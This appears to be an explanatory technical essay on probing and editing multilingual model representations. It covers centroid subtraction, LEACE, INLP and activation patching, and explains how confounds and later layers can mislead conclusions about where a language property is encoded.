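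The language-agnostic parts still contain language information. A new linear classifier was 50% to 80% accurate at identifying the languages used to fit LEACE, and almost perfect at identifying other languages. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the classifier's text came from a different collection than the text used to fit LEACE.

An even simpler explanation for the accuracy gains is that the edited model receives information from an English translation, which the unedited model doesn't have. The gains show that the vectors from the English version are useful, not that language identity was lowering the model's accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore also trained models to produce such vectors themselves, using translations only during training. These models beat two other training methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but training improved accuracy less than direct editing did.

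## What a drop in accuracy says about where a property is encoded

Choenni and Shutova concluded that encoders store typological properties in the relative positions of languages. This is a claim about where a property is encoded, and "where" can mean at least four things, each of which requires a different experiment.

| Meaning of "where" | Example | Suitable experiment |
|---|---|---|
| In the offsets between languages | The Spanish and Hindi averages differ, and word order is part of the reason | Centroid subtraction, with controls |
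| In a direction or subspace | Past-tense sentences lie further along the same line in every language | Removing that direction and retraining the probe |
| In a layer | A probe can recognize tense from layer 6 but not from layer 2 | Training a new probe at each layer |
| At a point that the output depends on | Changing a vector after layer 6 changes the predicted word | Editing the vector there and running the remaining layers |

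Centroid subtraction removes only the offsets between languages, so it can show that a particular probe depends on them. It can't identify the direction that encodes the property, because it leaves variation within each language intact. Repeating it at every layer shows how much the probe depends on the offsets at each layer, but not which layer computed the property. To learn whether the model's output depends on the offsets, a researcher would have to put the centered vectors back into the network.

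Punglia and colleagues draw similar distinctions for language itself. They ask separately whether a set of directions follows the differences between translations, whether removing those directions removes language identity, and whether editing them improves the model's answers.

### A misleading drop

Even a claim about offsets can be wrong. Suppose past-tense sentences average 1 on one axis and all others average 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, and language has no effect of its own on the axis. A probe that labels values above 0.5 as past tense is right about 89% of the time in any language.

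Now suppose that 80% of the sentences in language A are in the past tense, but only 20% of those in language B. Perhaps the A sample comes from novels and the B sample from instruction manuals. The centroids on this axis are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the grand mean is 0.5. Centering with the grand mean added back lowers every value in A by 0.3 and raises every value in B by 0.3. Past-tense sentences in A now average 0.7 and non-past sentences in B average 0.3, both close to the probe's cut-off. The probe classifies only 69% of the sentences in these two groups correctly. It classifies 98% of the remaining sentences correctly, but there are far fewer of them, so its overall accuracy is about 75%.

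The probe used only tense, but a researcher might infer from the drop in accuracy that it relied on language identity. Accuracy drops because each centroid contained part of the tense information. A random shift of the same size would hardly affect the probe, so the usual control would not reveal the mistake. Training a new probe on this axis would not help either, since 0.5 is still the best cut-off for the two languages together.

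The tense information is still there after centering. A probe trained on language A alone could reach about 92% accuracy both before and after centering, with a cut-off that accounts for how frequent the past tense is. Centering has only made the same value mean different things in A and B.

The size of the drop depends on how unequal the frequencies are:

| Past-tense sentences in A and B | Accuracy before centering | Accuracy after centering |
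|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 89% | 89% |
| 60% and 40% | 89% | 88% |
| 80% and 20% | 89% | 75% |
| 90% and 10% | 89% | 64% |
| 100% and 0% | 89% | 50% |

In the last row, every sentence in A has the property and none in B does, so it is a language-level property. The probe's accuracy falls to chance, although the probe measures tense just as well as in the first row.

LEACE and mean projection have the same problem. If a linear score averages 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for others in every language, its average for a whole language equals the fraction of that language's sentences that are in the past tense. An edit that gives all languages the same mean also gives them the same average score, so the score can no longer average 1 and 0 in every language unless the past tense is equally common in all of them. In the example, the centroids differ only on the tense axis, so mean projection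 would delete that axis and reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%.

Biologists face the same difficulty when they combine measurements from several laboratory batches. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain that subtracting each batch's mean shrinks real differences between study groups if the groups are unevenly spread over the batches. With languages as batches and tense as the group, subtracting each language's mean shrinks the average difference between past-tense and other sentences in the example from 1 to 0.64.

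One remedy is to compute each centroid from equal numbers of sentences with and without the property. Both centroids in the example would then be 0.5, so the edit would leave this axis unchanged. If language B also had a real offset of 2, its balanced centroid would be 2.5, and the subtraction would remove exactly that offset. Computing the centroids from translations of the same sentences gives a similar balance for properties that survive translation, such as topic, but not for grammatical gender, which Spanish has and Turkish lacks.

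### Subtracting only part of a centroid

For a language-level property, balancing is impossible, since no Spanish sentence in the data has the label "verb last". One might instead try to subtract only the part of a centroid that a language does not share with others of the same word order. Let c_v be the average centroid of the languages with value v. The edit for a language ℓ with that value is

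x′ = x − (μ_ℓ − c_v)

After this edit, all languages with the same word order have the same centroid, but the two word-order groups still have different centroids. If a word-order probe still works, that alone does not show that the remaining difference represents word order.

However, the edit keeps the groups apart whatever the labels mean. In the earlier one-number example, Spanish is centered at 4, Russian at 3, Hindi at −2 and Japanese at −3, and each language's values are spread evenly within 1 of its centroid. Suppose a coin toss labels Spanish and Hindi "heads" and Russian and Japanese "tails". On the original values, a probe with a single cut-off is at most 62.5% accurate. The group averages are 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so after the partial subtraction Spanish and Hindi are centered at 1 and Russian and Japanese at 0. A cut-off of 0.5 is now 75% accurate. The edit has improved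 a probe for a meaningless property and made Spanish and Hindi appear to share a representation of it.

The improvement comes from the labels, which the edit uses to decide where to move each language. Applying the edit to a new language would require knowing the word order that the probe is supposed to predict. The edit would also leave a language unchanged if no other language had the same word order. In Choenni and Shutova's test set, Marathi was the only language with the verb last, so c_v would be its own centroid.

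Nygaard and colleagues warn about a closely related procedure, which estimates batch effects and group differences together and then removes only the batch effects. Any error in a batch's estimated effect shifts all of that batch's measurements together, so a later test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Taking more measurements per batch doesn't solve this, because the reported margin of error shrinks along with the true one. When they reanalyzed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, adjusting the data this way before testing produced 2,011 apparently affected genes, while including the batches in the statistical test itself produced 11.

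Their formulas also show why language-level properties are an extreme case. If a language has n₁ sentences with a property and n₂ without it, its contribution to the comparison is

1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 sentences per language, each language in the 80/20 example contributes 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 for balanced samples. For a language-level property, one of the two numbers is zero in every language, so every language contributes zero. Adding more Spanish sentences would not help to separate the effect of word order from the effect of being Spanish.

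The relevant sample size is therefore the number of languages. A sounder test would compute the difference between the two group averages from some languages and check whether it predicts the word order of unrelated ones, which doesn't require centroid subtraction. Success across many language families would be evidence of a shared component related to word order, though other features that tend to accompany word order could also explain the result.

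### Offsets and shared directions in XLM-R

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen studied how much of the difference between languages is an offset. They used XLM-R token vectors from 88 languages, with about 262,000 tokens for most of them. For each language, they computed the mean vector and the subspace spanned by the directions in which its vectors varied most. Half of these subspaces had 335 or fewer of the 768 dimensions.

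One test of whether XLM-R's predictions depend on each language's subspace projected the vectors at one layer onto a subspace, ran the remaining layers and measured how well the model predicted hidden words. Projecting a language's vectors onto its own subspace did little harm. Projecting them onto another language's subspace did much more, but shifting that subspace to pass through the first language's mean removed most of the additional damage in the middle layers. The languages' vectors therefore vary in similar directions around different centers.

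After centering, the differences between languages' subspaces in layers 6 to 11 were on average no larger than those from rotating a subspace by five degrees or stretching and shrinking its axes by a factor of 1.6. These differences are small for word prediction, but stretching and shrinking hundreds of axes by a factor of 1.6 would still be enough for a nonlinear classifier to recognize a language.

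Chang and colleagues then used linear discriminant analysis to find language-sensitive axes, meaning axes where a vector's position can be used to tell a lot about its language. They call an axis language-neutral if the position is of little use for this. Linear discriminant analysis finds directions along which groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Along the axes it found, languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. Shifting vectors to another language's mean and projecting them onto its subspace increased the share of XLM-R's predicted tokens that were in that language's vocabulary from 10% to 47%.

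The same analysis found axes for a token's position in the text and for its part of speech. Nouns, verbs and adjectives from different languages formed the same clusters along the part-of-speech axes. If language means coincide along such an axis, centering doesn't move the vectors along it, and a probe that uses only that axis will keep its accuracy.

These results support the view that some properties are stored mainly in offsets and others in shared directions. However, the evidence for shared directions is mostly visual, and Chang and colleagues assigned parts of speech to tokens without considering the surrounding sentences. They also caution that the model can use an axis differently in two languages even when both have the same distribution along it. Language means may also partly reflect topic, since the texts in different languages covered different subjects.

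Testing a probe on new languages gives more direct evidence of shared directions. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes on mBERT's word vectors in seven languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish. They then tested the probes on languages such as Tagalog and Yoruba without further training. The probes recognized nouns well in the new languages, but not adjectives. Because every language has both nouns and other words, a probe can't succeed at this task by recognizing the language and giving the same answer for every word.

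Language can change how concepts are arranged, as well as add an offset to their vectors. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English together with another language. The choice of second language changed where English concepts lay relative to each other, even after the researchers aligned the models' vectors. Subtracting the English centroid can't undo this, because it moves all English vectors by the same amount.

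The directions for different languages also do not act independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that differences between pairs of languages form stable directions in large language models, but these directions overlap more for similar languages. Adding them to a model's vectors systematically changed the scores of possible next words, but gave only limited control over the text the model wrote.

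For facts, we can check which parts of a model are shared across languages by looking at its output. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) splits a model's weights into a subspace shared by all languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the shared subspace affected all languages almost equally, while removing one language's remainder mainly made the model forget the facts in that language. These results are stronger evidence of sharing than the failure of an external probe, because they show what the model itself can do.

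### Later layers can rebuild what an edit removes

A frozen probe's accuracy drops most at the layer where the probe is most sensitive to the edit, which is not necessarily where the property is encoded. When Punglia and colleagues removed the language means at every layer of their four models, the frozen language probes failed most at layer 0 or 1, but retrained probes succeeded at every layer.

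Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove a property from one layer of English BERT, ran the following layers, and trained new probes on their outputs. When the target words were visible, BERT largely recovered coarse parts of speech after removal from any of the first seven layers, and probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. After removal from higher layers, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate.

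With the target words hidden, the pattern was reversed. After part-of-speech information was removed from layer 2, probes on all later layers had between 32.7% and 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common class. Removal from the upper layers was easier to recover from.

INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use, so later layers could have recovered the information by turning what remained in nonlinear form into a linear form. If the word is visible, later layers can also recompute its part of speech from whatever still identifies the word. Elazar and colleagues also did not edit the special markers at the start and end of the text, so information could have passed through these.

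The layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to the layer where removing a property most harms word prediction. When the words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage, compared with removing random directions, around layer 3 and again at layer 12, but probes recognized part of speech accurately only toward the last layers. When the words were visible, removal from layer 11 did the most damage, about 41 points, although probes were more than 80% accurate at every layer.

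This experiment also helps explain the earlier finding that removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer hardly changed its word predictions. When words were masked, removing that information from the middle layers did lower accuracy, mainly in layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries before the last layer, although the loss in accuracy for phrase starts was small.

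These comparisons between layers are approximate because the number of removed dimensions varied, and Elazar and colleagues advise caution in reading the results causally. Still, the recovery matters for centroid subtraction. If a researcher centered mBERT's vectors at layer 3 and ran the remaining layers, the vectors would still distinguish Spanish words from Hindi ones, and later layers could use that distinction to recreate the offset. An unchanged output would then not show that the model didn't use language identity.

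Conclusions about layers also depend on the kind of probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares methods for finding which language a model uses internally. A probe based directly on the model's vectors found language structure in earlier layers, and a weaker preference for English, than methods that decode the vectors into words. Because the two kinds of method disagreed systematically, neither is enough on its own to establish which language a model uses internally, or in which layer.

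### Which encoding the model uses

A vector may encode the same information in several ways, only one of which the model uses. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding *functional* if the model relies on it for its predictions and *spurious* if only a probe does. They used agreement sentences like those of Canby and colleagues, in which English BERT must choose between verb forms such as "goes" and "go". BERT can't do this reliably without using the subject's grammatical number somehow.

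Separate linear probes for grammatical number in BERT's nouns and verbs had nearly opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly at right angles in the later ones. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and a single probe trained on nouns and verbs together worked just as well, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT has one representation of number.

Lasri and colleagues then used INLP to remove the number directions for one kind of word from the vectors of another. Removing the noun directions from the subject's vector made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, while removing the verb directions from the same vector had little effect. The result was the opposite at the position of the hidden verb. BERT therefore uses different encodings of number for nouns and verbs, even though one probe can decode both.

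This experiment suggests a better way to test whether grammar is encoded jointly across languages. A researcher could find the directions for grammatical number in Spanish, remove them from French vectors inside mBERT, and check whether mBERT makes more agreement errors in French. As a control, the researcher could remove the same number of directions found for an unrelated property. Unlike subtracting a Spanish centroid before applying a probe, this would test a property that varies within each language and measure the model's own behavior.

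Lasri and colleagues also traced how grammatical number travels from the subject to the verb. Removing it from the subject's vector caused errors only up to layer 8, while removing it from the hidden verb's vector caused errors only from about layer 9 onward, after the information had moved. They also blocked attention, the mechanism that lets one token's vector draw on another's. Preventing the verb from attending to the subject over several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Preventing all tokens from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, which shows that much of the information reached the verb through other words. BERT therefore stores number in different words' vectors at different layers.

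### Erasure and activation patching in a vision-language encoder

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues compared two ways of locating the problem that makes MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2 work much better for some languages than for others. Both encoders turn images and captions into vectors so that a matching pair is close together. On 1,000 images, MetaCLIP-2 ranked the correct caption first 78.1% of the time on average in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, but only 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu.

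One possible explanation is that the language part of a caption's final vector interferes with its meaning. A linear classifier identified the language of a MetaCLIP-2 vector 99.8% of the time. Averaging the vectors of an image's captions in the six high-resource languages also gave indirect evidence for interference. It raised retrieval from 78.1% to 95.5%, perhaps because the language parts canceled out.

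To test this explanation, Han and colleagues used LEACE to remove language from the final vectors. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 languages. They attribute this to fitting LEACE on captions from a different collection. The table shows how often the correct caption ranked first, in percent.

| Edit | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
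|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

LEACE changed retrieval little more than random removal did. Removing 128 directions with INLP also had little effect, although the classifier was still 47% accurate for MetaCLIP-2 and 50% for SigLIP-2 afterwards. The gap between the languages therefore doesn't come from linearly readable language identity in the final vector, and the benefit of averaging must have another cause.

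The test's design may partly explain this null result. Retrieval is scored separately for each language, so the candidates share an offset that, as in translation mining, hardly affects their ranking. A test on a collection that mixes languages would be more informative.

Han and colleagues then used activation patching, which replaces a vector inside a running network with the corresponding vector from another input. Both encoders build a caption's final vector from the vector at the end of the text. The researchers ran MetaCLIP-2 on a Swahili caption, stopped after 21 of its 24 layers, and replaced the end vector with that of an English caption for the same image. They kept the Swahili caption's other token vectors and ran the last three layers as usual.

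Retrieval for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as for English captions (69.4%). The next table shows the average percentage for the five low-resource languages with different replacement vectors.

| Replacement for the end vector | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 21.7 |
| English caption of the same image | 73.4 | 66.6 |
| English caption of a different image | 7.7 | 5.2 |
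| Random vector of the same length | 1.6 | 3.2 |

In the test with captions of different images, the encoders also had three layers left. For the random vectors, Han and colleagues used the layer where patching worked best. Both controls made retrieval much worse, so the replacement has to carry the right content, and looking like an English vector is not enough. The replacement doesn't have to be English, since Swahili retrieval reached 78.7% with the end vector of a French caption and 88.0% with the average over six high-resource languages.

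Patching doesn't show that language identity made the Swahili end vector inadequate, because the English vector differs from it both in language and in how well it represents the image's content, and patching changes both. The near-perfect match with the English score suggests that the last three layers mostly passed on the content of the English caption. Patching does show that the Swahili end vector is already inadequate after layer 21, and that the last three layers can produce a good result from a better vector.

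The gain from replacing the end vector after layer 21 doesn't show that the problem begins there either. The same replacement after layer 5 raised average retrieval for the low-resource languages only from 44.1% to 45.5%. At layer 5, the end vector may contain little of the caption's meaning, and it still collects information from the Swahili words in later layers. If the encoder represents those words poorly, replacing the end vector early can't help much. Replacing a vector in the middle of the text after layer 21 raised retrieval to 49.6%, a smaller gain than replacing the end vector at that layer, so the other positions also carry some useful content.

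Han and colleagues found that they could also improve retrieval by changing the first layers. They trained the first four layers of MetaCLIP-2 and the first three of SigLIP-2 on translated captions and left the rest fixed. Average retrieval for the low-resource languages rose to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and 38.8% in SigLIP-2, and Swahili retrieval in MetaCLIP-2 rose to 42.1%. Training SigLIP-2 on only the six high-resource languages instead reduced low-resource retrieval from 38% to 16% on a smaller test set. An intervention can thus work at both an early layer and a late one, and neither has to be where the problem arose.

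The basic result also holds in three other encoders. The replacement, made with one layer left to run, raised Swahili retrieval from 6.5% to 60.8% in AltCLIP, from 26.1% to 56.6% in NLLB-CLIP-L, and from 25.6% to 61.7% in mSigLIP.

Nonlinear language information might still contribute to the failure. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to erase language from the final vectors, but a new classifier could still identify the language 65% to 98% of the time. Retrieval scores fell by 2 to 27 points, and they could not tell whether the cause was the partial loss of language information or general damage to the vectors. They claim only to show where the failure appears in a trained encoder. It could still be caused by too little training text, the way the encoder splits words into tokens, or the training process.

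Erasure tests whether the rest of a computation depends on some information. When LEACE is applied to the final vector, the only step left to test is the comparison between captions and images. Patching tests whether inserting a replacement vector at a given point is enough to restore the right output. Because the whole vector is replaced, information unrelated to the property under study can help restore that output.

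Centroids could make patching more specific. Instead of replacing the whole Swahili end vector, a researcher could add the difference between the English and Swahili centroids at the same layer and then run the remaining layers:

x′ = x − μ_Swahili + μ_English

Subtracting the Swahili centroid from the Swahili caption's vector and adding the English centroid would change the offset but keep the caption's deviation from its language's average. If retrieval improved far more than after a random shift of equal length, the offset would be part of the problem. If it did not, but using the English caption's full vector still helped, the encoder would more likely have failed to represent the caption's content. Both centroids would have to come from captions of the same images. Otherwise the shift would also reflect differences in subject matter between the two samples.
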